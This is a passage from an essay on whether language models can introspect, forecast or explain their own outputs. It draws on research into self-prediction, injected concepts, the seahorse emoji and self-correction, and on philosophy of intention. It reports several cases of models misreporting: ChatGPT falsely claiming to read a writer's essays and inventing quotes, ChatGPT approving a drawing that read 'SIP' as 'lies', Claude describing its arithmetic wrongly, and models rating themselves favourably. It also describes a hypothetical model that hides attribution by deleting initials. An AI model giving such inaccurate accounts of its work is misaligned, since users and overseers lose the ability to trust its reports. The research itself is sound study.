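Binder and colleagues also tested whether models can forecast answers that vary because of sampling, as the boat does. If a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast a 70% probability that the second letter is "a". On animal questions, training on its own behaviour cut the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. Training a model on another model's behaviour brought the error down only to 21.3.

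The researchers suggest that the network first computes the answer, "Fuji", in its middle layers and then works out the second letter in later ones. That would also explain why the trained models failed on longer answers, where they couldn't beat the simple guess when forecasting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, and a network can't fit that much computation into the few it has for a forecast. Initials that come after three hundred tokens about a boat would probably be just as hard to forecast.

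Models also had no advantage in forecasting whether they would give in to a user's doubts, for instance by changing an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama forecast its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o forecasting Llama's behaviour.

### Introspect-Bench

Since Binder and colleagues had to train their models first, their results leave open whether models can forecast without such training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested this with Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 questions published in March 2026. It has four tasks:

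- The model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give to a creative-writing request at a temperature of zero.
- The model predicts how it will resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it in writing.
- The model reads a text it wrote and picks out, from several similar prompts, the one that produced it.
- The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

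Only the word and dilemma tasks are forecasts. The clue task was too easy to reveal much, because every model scored above 90%.

On the word task, the share of words the models got right ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, with an average of 52.3% across the ten listed models. The results also include a "Self Introspection" score of 54.55%, but the paper doesn't explain how it relates to the others.

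This result is more impressive if the predicted words were further ahead. The main text gives a range of one to ten words, but the appendix describes tests only on the first three. A network computes probabilities for its first word as soon as it has read the request, so forecasting that word takes little foresight. Forecasting the tenth word takes more, because it depends on the nine before it. If the appendix is right, the scores measure foresight over a much shorter distance than the gap between a boat's mast and the initials.

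On average across the four tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). If models had no such advantage, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the advantage, and because it combines the tasks, it doesn't show an advantage on word forecasts in particular.

The dilemma task looked further ahead. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They collected a model's probabilities for the two options in three ways: an immediate answer, a forecast of what it would conclude after reasoning step by step, and its actual conclusion after doing so. To compare these, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

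KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p is the conclusion after reasoning, q is either the forecast or the immediate answer, and the sum covers both options. It is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose a model favours option A with a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. An immediate answer of 0.4 would have a divergence of 0.33, and a forecast of 0.7 would have a divergence of only 0.03.

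The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT 5.2 were much closer to its eventual conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues call this definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a prompt that mentions detailed reasoning may simply lead the network to consider the dilemma more carefully. Their follow-up on another model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. When they asked for a forecast, one late layer drew on more of the dilemma's text, which they conjecture produces a broader analysis. The evidence is also weak because they didn't compare GPT 5.2's forecasts with another model's forecasts of GPT 5.2. Still, the result suggests that a network can take more of a question into account without writing anything down.

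### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model may predict its own output better than another model does simply because the two models are so different. If Llama and GPT-4o learned to respond differently, each will predict the other poorly, even if neither has any access to its own hidden states.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models. Some were nearly identical, differing only in the random numbers that training started from. For a piece of text C and two possible next words, they calculated each model's actual preference,

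d = log P(word 1 | C) − log P(word 2 | C)

They then asked the model which word was the better continuation and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own values of d better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found instead that how well one model's stated preferences matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no additional agreement when a model was compared with itself.

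A similar test used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models usually identified the grammatical one, but the correlation between how strongly they stated a preference and the probabilities they gave the sentences never exceeded 0.25. Likewise, a model might correctly say that "jgs" is a likelier ending than "hjw" for an ASCII drawing of a boat without drawing on the probabilities it would use to finish the picture.

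The researchers suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they trained their models to forecast and didn't control for similarity. The average over other models in Introspect-Bench doesn't control for similarity either. But choosing between two words differs from forecasting one's own answer, and the researchers allow that larger commercial models might do better.

Newer models don't seem better at forecasting their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of situations. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. The table gives the correlation between different forecasts and what the models did.

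| Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

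Models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and they described themselves more favourably. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly come from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Their explanation fits the success with "Fuji". A network can compute one short answer within a forward pass, but no single forward pass contains the rate at which it does something, such as adding initials to drawings, across hundreds of situations.

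Other recent tests disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about their own behaviour and on the same kind of claims about each other's, and found that they were no better at predicting themselves. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage either. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, do. Some of that advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, though the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write any. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

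Models can sometimes forecast a short answer, but a failure to forecast initials at the end of a long drawing would be unsurprising in any current model. Such a failure would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model reasons.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model can also carry out a process and describe it wrongly. The Anthropic researchers who found the plan for "rabbit" traced how the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, while the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they produced 95.

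When asked how it had solved an addition problem, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but researchers found that the network had used a different one. They think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process.

The features for 6 and 9 were also active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation, which required a similar sum. When the researchers replaced them with features for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So these features contributed to Claude's arithmetic, although its explanation left them out. The false explanation therefore does not prove that Claude did no arithmetic.

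People make this kind of mistake too. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites classic psychology experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes.

Claude was describing a calculation it had already done, but forecasts can go wrong for the same reason. Dong and colleagues used probes to estimate the length of a reply from the hidden states for the prompt, whereas the models that Binder and colleagues trained couldn't usefully forecast the length of their own replies. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a network may well contain information about its reply that the model can't put into words. If the model in the signature case had forecast a boat with no initials, its hidden states might still have contained information about the initials.

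### What would count as introspection

Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection in a model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately reports an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence about elephants, then judges from that sentence whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

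Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like learning that you have a fever by reading a thermometer. On their definition, introspection has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did. These results support the objection to the lightweight definition, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to report because the setting is outside the network.

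In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for introspective awareness. In the table's examples, a hypothetical model has just drawn the last wave and has to report what it is about to write.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a report about "jgs" could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | The model reports "hjw" when its hidden states favour "jgs" |
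| Grounding | The report would change if the internal state changed | The model reports "jgs" only because it has read that boats often end that way |
| Internality | The report doesn't depend on reading its own output | The model has already written "j" and infers the rest |
| Metacognitive representation | The network registers that it is in this state, before or while reporting it | A strong tendency to write "jgs" takes over the answer |

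The last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word has become likely.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey used steering vectors, like those that Maar and colleagues used to change rhymes, to create a known internal state against which he could check the model's reports. To make the vector for "bread", he took Claude's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He added the vector in one layer, at different strengths, while the model answered a different question. He told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before it wrote the injected word, so that it couldn't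 have inferred the answer from its own text.

Across 50 words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, neither model reported an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose right answer was "no". But when the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether anything was unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed.

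Some failures resemble the signature case. When "amphitheaters" was injected at a late layer, Claude first denied detecting anything, then wrote the word in the middle of a sentence where it didn't belong, and only then reported an injection. When "ocean" was injected, Claude denied noticing anything and then wrote that the ocean was calm.

Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments don't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. They offer indirect evidence, because a general impulse to write "bread" doesn't by itself answer a question about whether someone injected a thought. (Another experiment in the paper, which inserted words into Claude's replies, bears more on intention.)

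### Detecting something without knowing what

Critics first asked whether injections simply make a model more likely to answer "yes", and in one small model they do. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*, and the model seemed to detect strong injections in the first layer with 97% accuracy. They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injections, so the apparent detection was just a shift towards "yes".

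*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same problem in other small open models, but notes that it may not arise in a model as large as Claude Opus 4.

Hahami and colleagues got better evidence when they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the same small model which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A general shift towards "yes" can't explain that result. The model could do this only when the injection was in the early layers, but it evidently had some usable information about which sentence the injection affected.

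Larger open models may detect an injection without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there wasn't one. At its best layer, Qwen reported a real injection 54% of the time, but it named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

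If the models had access to the content, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect only that something is unusual, and name the right concept when the injection makes its name likely enough to write. In a further test on Qwen, they stopped injecting before the model began its answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injections were in the later layers.

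Even the reports of detection may partly reflect a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At one setting, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so this tendency probably explains only part of the result.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma 3 27B that promote the answer "No" by default when the model is asked whether it detects an injected concept. Features earlier in the network react to an injection and suppress these "No" features. Other parts of the network were mainly responsible for naming the concept. Before the training that turned Gemma into an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

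Later training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the hidden states that leads the model to refuse requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Models may therefore fail to report some internal states partly because training taught them to deny having any.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes injections that ended before the question, so any trace of them could remain only in the stored hidden states. By default, the injections had almost no effect on the answers. When the prompt explained how a model might use those stored states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with false alarms in 0.8% of trials.

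All these injections put something into the hidden states that the context does not account for. A tendency to write "jgs", by contrast, would come from training and fit the drawing. A model that was good at detecting injected concepts might therefore find nothing unusual to report just before it signed the boat.

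## Noticing a problem in a text already written

Before the model signs the boat, "jgs" is one of several likely continuations. Once written, the letters are part of the text, and every later forward pass can use them just as it uses the user's request. A model can therefore miss a problem and then describe it one question later, even though the network hasn't changed.

### What the next forward pass gains

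The written letters give the network information it didn't have before. In the invented example, the chance that the model follows the last wave with a gap and "jgs" is 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.96, or about 21%. Sampling determines whether it does. In information theory, learning that an event with probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits, here about 2.2.

With the temperature close to zero, sampling adds no information, but writing the letters still helps with computation. A network processes each token from the bottom layer to the top, and a layer can use results only from the layers below it. Suppose the network arrives at "j" in its last few layers. Only those layers are left to work out whose initials these are and whether they belong on an original drawing. The next forward pass can't continue from that point, because its lower layers have no access to what the upper layers computed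 at earlier positions. In an ordinary transformer, the only way to get a result from the top of the network back to the bottom is to write it as a token, so the whole network can work on "jgs" once it is in the text.

Some mistakes are also easier to catch than to avoid, for people as well as models. It takes one multiplication to reject GPT-4's false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677, but establishing by trial division that 9677 is prime takes testing all 25 primes below 100.

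### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard for the characters computers can display, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, people noticed that chatbots would say it did and then fail to produce one. Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, began a post on vgel.me by asking GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a seahorse emoji exists, and none of them answered well. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 stringing together emoji of horses, unicorns and sea animals, with comments such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all." It eventually gave the right answer and suggested combining existing emoji.

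The models made two separate mistakes. The first was to treat the seahorse emoji as real. Many people also believe it exists, and duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Vogel's suggestion that models may have picked this up from them. Or models may have generalised from the other sea animals that have an emoji, as people could also have done. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

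The second mistake was to write a fish or a horse. Vogel investigated this with a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring step to the hidden state from a layer partway up, to show which tokens score highest at that point. This requires access to the hidden states, so she analysed an open model from Meta's Llama 3 family, not GPT-5 or Claude. According to Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), Vogel found that the late layers represented something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", which was what the model was supposed to write. The network failed when it had to turn this into a token.

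At that step, the network compares its final hidden state h with a list of numbers u(i) for each token i in its vocabulary:

z(i) = u(i) · h

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang as saying that the sampler ends up with the closest token available, such as a fish. As a toy example of how this happens, suppose h has three numbers, 1 for "sea", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji".

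| Possible output | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji (doesn't exist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last row would win if it were available. Without it, the fish and the horse tie. (In a real model, an emoji can also take several tokens.)

Spicker argues that the network has no way to tell an exact match from an approximation and writes both with the same confidence. That may go too far. In the toy version at T = 1, the fish and the horse each get a probability of about 42%, whereas a real seahorse emoji would get 53%, well ahead of the next candidates. A weak or divided lead is therefore some sign that the match is only approximate. Spicker also says that the final layer contains information about how good the approximation is, though a network would have to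 learn to use it.

A wrong emoji is much easier to notice once it is in the text. A commenter on Hacker News notes that after "there is a seahorse emoji" and a picture of a horse, something like "oops" is a likely continuation. But noticing that a horse isn't a seahorse doesn't correct the belief that a seahorse emoji exists, so the model tries again. Another commenter had asked ChatGPT why language models make this mistake, and it gave a sensible explanation. Even with that explanation already in the text, ChatGPT contradicted it by adding as a "fun fact" that Unicode does have a seahorse emoji, then went into the usual loop.

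The seahorse emoji example shows that an output can be misleading about what came before it. Vogel's analysis suggests that the model represented a seahorse in advance but had no way to write it, though someone who saw only the fish emoji might conclude that the model had confused two animals. The logit lens only reads hidden states, however, so the evidence would be stronger if removing "sea" from the hidden state made the model write only horse emojis.

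Unlike in the seahorse case, nothing prevented the right output in the signature case. The model could have ended its reply at the last wave, so the seahorse case doesn't explain why it wrote "jgs". But in both cases, the model can examine a particular choice much more thoroughly after making it.

Later models mostly avoid the loop. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* put the question to GPT-5.4 and four other models, and all five said no. Opper's *Is there a sea horse emoji?* told Claude Opus 4.6 to output the emoji if there was one, and it replied that none existed. Kimi K2.5 still said yes in Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji*. A model that has learned this one fact never starts looking for the emoji, although Spicker had argued that no amount of factual training data would solve the problem. The case became famous, so the improvement may have little to do with better checking. When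 heise tried Gemini, it answered correctly and mentioned the online discussion unprompted.

### Does the model need more than the visible text?

When a model writes "Wait, no" partway through an answer, it might be reacting to the words it has already written or to something else in its hidden states. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence about this. The researchers pushed a model off topic by changing its hidden states while it answered. Sometimes the model stopped partway through and started again. In 146 such episodes, a group of features associated with self-correction was on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in answers with no correction. After the model corrected itself, their activity fell but was still 2.1 times as high as in those answers.

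In the example the researchers examine most closely, these features began to change before the model wrote anything about a mistake. The model also restarted when the researchers put off-topic text into the answer themselves, so reading the text was enough to prompt a restart. They therefore don't claim that the model was monitoring its own hidden states.

This means a model doesn't need to remember choosing "jgs" to recognise the problem in the boat drawing. It could do just as well with a drawing by a different model. Its explanation is good evidence of how it reads drawings, but much weaker evidence of how it made this one.

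### A drawing of "lies" that read "SIP"

Having the text as input helps only if the model can read it. In 2023, the blogger behind AI Weirdness asked ChatGPT to draw the word "lies" in text characters and rate the result. The drawing clearly read "SIP". ChatGPT called it fairly accurate and recognisable as "lies", but said the letters could be better aligned. When the blogger suggested that the drawing read "SIP", ChatGPT still answered that it read "lies".

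ChatGPT might have been defending its earlier answer, so the blogger pasted the drawing into a new conversation and asked what word it showed. ChatGPT answered "HELLO", and Google's Bard answered "Google" for the same drawing. Apparently neither model could read it, and each gave a likely answer instead. In the first conversation, the likely answer was the word the user had asked for.

Premise 2 of the argument from lack of foresight, that the model can recognise the problem when asked, is therefore false for this drawing. The wrong letters are poor evidence that ChatGPT was careless, because it might have checked them as carefully as it could and still approved them.

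Luo and colleagues measured how well later models read text drawings. For each drawing, a model chose one of four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some models received the drawing as text, and some also received it as an image.

| Model | Correct from text | Correct from an image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 76% |
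| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 77% |

Models had clearly become better since GPT-3.5 at reading drawings given as text, but two of the three better models still did much worse with text than with an image. The test limited answers to 50 tokens, which left little room to work through a drawing row by row. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may underestimate what current models can do.

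The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o make five drawings of each subject, and used an image-recognition network called CLIP to assess them. CLIP scored about 0.55 at identifying whether two drawings showed the same kind of thing, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers attribute this partly to the drawings and partly to CLIP, so the score is weak evidence of how well the models draw. They did not ask the models to judge their own drawings, which would have been the closest test of what went wrong with "lies".

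Stark's initials are easier for a model to recognise than the shape of her boat. The letters "jgs" are ordinary characters next to each other on one row, so a model could recognise them even if it couldn't tell that the drawing shows a boat. To see that "SIP" isn't "lies", however, a model has to combine strokes from several rows into letters. Models that can explain the signature therefore shouldn't be expected to notice every flaw in a drawing.

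### Producing, judging and correcting

A model can also be better at producing something than at judging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared models of the time, including GPT-4, with people. The study tested judgement by having a model choose the best of several answers instead of writing its own, and by asking it questions about something it had generated. The models often matched or beat people at producing text and images, but fell behind them at judging. People usually understand a kind of work before they can produce it, and someone who can write a good story can nearly always answer questions about it.

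So recognition is not always easier than production for a model. It was easier in only one of the two cases, "SIP" and the signature. Both results also make it risky to infer how well a model understands something from the quality of its output, whether the person arguing is a critic or a defender.

Even a model that can recognise a mistake may not find it without help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, then told them to look for problems in the answer and improve it, without hinting at whether it was right. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Apparently the request to look for problems led GPT-3.5 to change many correct answers.

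When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, the results were better, and GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems. Some improvement is unsurprising because this setup never changes an answer that is already right, but it shows that models could fix some of their mistakes once something outside had identified them. The user does this in the signature case by asking about "jgs". If the user had written only "Please check your drawing", the model might have praised the drawing or removed a part that was correct, such as the mast.

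In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same errors either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer, at three levels of difficulty. The 14 open models he tested, none of which had special training in written reasoning, were much worse at correcting the errors in their own answers than those in the user's message. He calls this a blind spot and reports an average rate of 64.5%.

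Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word hints that something is wrong but doesn't indicate what. The models evidently had most of the knowledge they needed to correct these errors, but usually carried on without doing so. Tsui attributes this to training on polished answers written by people, which rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Models that learn from whether their final answers are right can learn to correct themselves more easily, because fixing a mistake sometimes earns them a reward.

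In the last row of the signature table, the forward pass after "jgs" already has the initials as input, and it gives a probability of 0.90 to ending the reply. The defence that the model can't inspect text that doesn't exist no longer applies at that point. The model could have added a sentence warning that these were Joan Stark's initials. Models did interrupt themselves over the seahorse, but there the wrong picture came immediately after a promise of the right one. In the first Hugging Face set, every reply that contains a drawing with "jgs" ends right after the drawing, with no correction or comment. A model trained on such examples would learn to end the reply there.

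### Drafting the boat before answering

With written reasoning, the model can draft the boat, read it through and change it before answering. This doesn't guarantee a good result. seahorse-bench, a hobby project that records how models answer the emoji question, includes written reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model repeatedly proposes a dolphin and rejects it because it is a dolphin. It recognises the mistake every time but never concludes that the emoji doesn't exist. Kimi K2, by contrast, corrected itself and reached that conclusion. One Hacker News user reported that GPT-5 with written reasoning also reached it, after nearly two minutes.

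A less obvious failure is possible with the boat. The table uses the earlier invented numbers, in which 30 of 100 boats had initials. Suppose the boats in Stark's style are close copies of her work, and the model always notices "jgs" in a draft and deletes it.

| Draft | Runs out of 100 | If the model answers at once | If it drafts first and deletes any initials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Stark's boat, with "jgs" | 24 | A copy that credits her | A copy with no credit |
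| Copy of Stark's boat, no initials | 16 | A copy with no credit | A copy with no credit |
| Another boat, with "jgs" | 6 | A boat that wrongly credits her | An acceptable boat |
| Another boat, no initials | 54 | An acceptable boat | An acceptable boat |

The number of drawings with a visible problem falls from 30 to zero, but the number of uncredited copies rises from 16 to 40. The user is now less likely to discover that the boat is Stark's, because the initials were the only clue. If the model instead throws away every draft with initials and starts again, it avoids many of the copies, but not those that never had initials.

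How the model revises the draft is therefore some evidence of what it has noticed. To delete the three letters, it only has to treat initials as out of place. Replacing the whole boat makes sense if it has connected the drawing with Stark and with the request for an original. If it writes out these connections and they lead it to draw a different boat, it has deliberated in text, though the written reasoning may not report the real process. With the same knowledge, the model might instead answer at once, produce the first boat, and explain the initials afterwards.

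### What the later explanation is evidence of

The explanation in the original case shows that the knowledge was available, as premise 2 requires, but not that the network used it when it drew the last wave. The tenant likewise knew what year it was when she misdated her letter.

"Available" could mean that the model notices the initials only when someone points to them, or that it finds them by itself when asked to look. Researchers could test this by showing the model the finished boat in new conversations, asking about "jgs" in some and, in others, only whether anything would be wrong with selling it as an original. They would also have to include boats without initials, to check that the model doesn't suspect a problem every time. If it flagged 90 of 100 signed boats but only 5 of 100 unsigned ones, it could clearly find the initials without a pointer, whereas flagging 90 of each would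 be very little evidence of that.

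## Writing a signature and intending to sign

When Joan Stark typed "jgs" under a drawing, she was claiming it as her work, and that purpose made the letters a signature. The model in the signature case put the same letters in the same kind of place. It could have written them without signing anything, and perhaps without intending to write them, though the user might naturally say that it signed the boat.

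### Writing a name without signing

A pen that rolls across a page can leave a mark that looks like someone's initials. An actor who signs a contract on stage intends to write the name, but the contract doesn't bind anyone. Stark intended both to write her initials and to vouch for the drawing with them. So even if the model intended to write "jgs", it may not have intended to sign.

Someone who reposts one of Stark's boats and leaves her initials on it, as the etiquette of ASCII art requires, is crediting her, not signing the drawing. People who know the initials will read them as credit whatever the copyist intended, so the model's boat can credit Stark even if nothing in the network aimed at that. But only Stark, or someone acting with her permission, could use those letters to vouch that a drawing is hers.

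### Sawing Smith's plank

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. He intentionally saws a plank but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank, although both descriptions refer to the same act.

Her test is to ask "Why are you doing that?" to learn the person's reason. If the man didn't know the plank was Smith's, he can't have a reason for sawing Smith's plank in particular. The table shows the test applied to someone who has never heard of Stark and copies her boat, mistaking the letters for seaweed.

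| Description of the act | Answer to "Why?" | Intentional? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a boat | "A friend asked for one" | Yes |
| Adding seaweed under the waves | "It was in the picture I copied" | Yes |
| Writing Joan Stark's initials | "I didn't know they were initials" | No |
| Crediting Joan Stark | "I've never heard of her" | No |

The model does know whose initials they are, so the tenant who misdated her letter is a closer comparison. She knew the year, and she dated the letter intentionally. But she didn't intentionally give it last year's date, because she wasn't using that knowledge when she wrote the digits. Similarly, if models can intend anything, this one might have intentionally drawn a boat without intentionally crediting Stark.

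Asking the model "Why?" wouldn't show whether the request worked as a reason inside the network. The model would probably reply that the user wanted a boat, which is a likely answer either way. Claude gave a similarly plausible answer when it said it had carried the 1.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. The man can say, even with his eyes shut, that he is sawing a plank, while a neighbour has to look. When the model explains the initials, it is more like the neighbour, because it is reading a finished drawing. A critic could argue that the model never intended the initials, since it had no such knowledge while writing them.

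To show how this knowledge differs from an observer's, Anscombe describes a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A network in the first stage of training is like the detective, because when its prediction differs from the text, the prediction has to change. A chatbot asked for an original drawing is more like the shopper. If it draws a boat with "jgs" under it, the mistake is in the drawing. That makes it natural to speak of the chatbot's intentions, though a vending machine also fails to do what someone asked when it delivers the wrong drink.

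### Ten carbon copies

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a counterexample to the idea that people always know what they are intentionally doing. In his essay "Intending" (1978), a man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, and he may not believe that it is. If all ten turn out legible, he has still made ten copies intentionally.

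Anscombe's defenders can reply that the man knows without looking that he is trying to make ten copies, and that he can check the last sheet and press harder next time. This seems right, but he still cannot predict the result. An agent can therefore intend something without knowing that it is happening.

So the critic can't infer that the model didn't intend to write "jgs" just because it didn't predict that it would. The model might also have intended to make an original drawing and failed without knowing it. But the man with the carbon paper is aiming to make ten copies. The model could have intended to credit Stark only if it was aiming to credit her, and nothing in the request suggested that aim.

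Foreseeing a result isn't enough for intending it either. The man may know that he is blunting his pencil, but he isn't pressing hard in order to blunt it. Likewise, even a latent plan to write "jgs" wouldn't show that the network was using the letters to give credit.

### What "jgs" means if nobody meant it

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything by its words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it can't, and so its words have no meaning. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that her statement is false, although it would be true if "bat" meant the equipment. Her intention therefore seems to determine what the word means.

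They think that all words depend on speakers' intentions, though these can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about the word "bat", as long as her concept of the animal explains why she says it. They deny that models have such concepts, because tokens often don't match units of meaning, the network receives the same numbers for "bat" whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment, and training teaches only which tokens tend to follow which.

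The point about "bat" is true of the network's input but not of its later layers, where hidden states depend on the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that training leads a network to represent "racket" differently when words such as "tennis" and "serve" are nearby. The planned "rabbit" in Claude's poem also poses a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because an internal representation did explain why the model wrote that word. They could reply that the representation was of a piece of text, not an animal.

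Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something because of its history. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. The name he uses refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model learns from text with the same history, so its words may refer too, if it counts as part of the community that uses them.

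Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When the owner uses the name for the aardvark, it doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some "lightweight" intention of this sort may be necessary, and leave open whether models can have it.

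Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbot output has meaning, without claiming that chatbots intend anything. They point out that people also produce words they didn't intend. Someone who says "tennis bat" when they mean to say "tennis racket" has still used the word "bat". If a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse gives a patient a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor never meant to give them.

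They also argue that critics of chatbots have to assume that the outputs mean something. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines that weren't in her work. Anyone who calls these statements false has to accept that they mean something.

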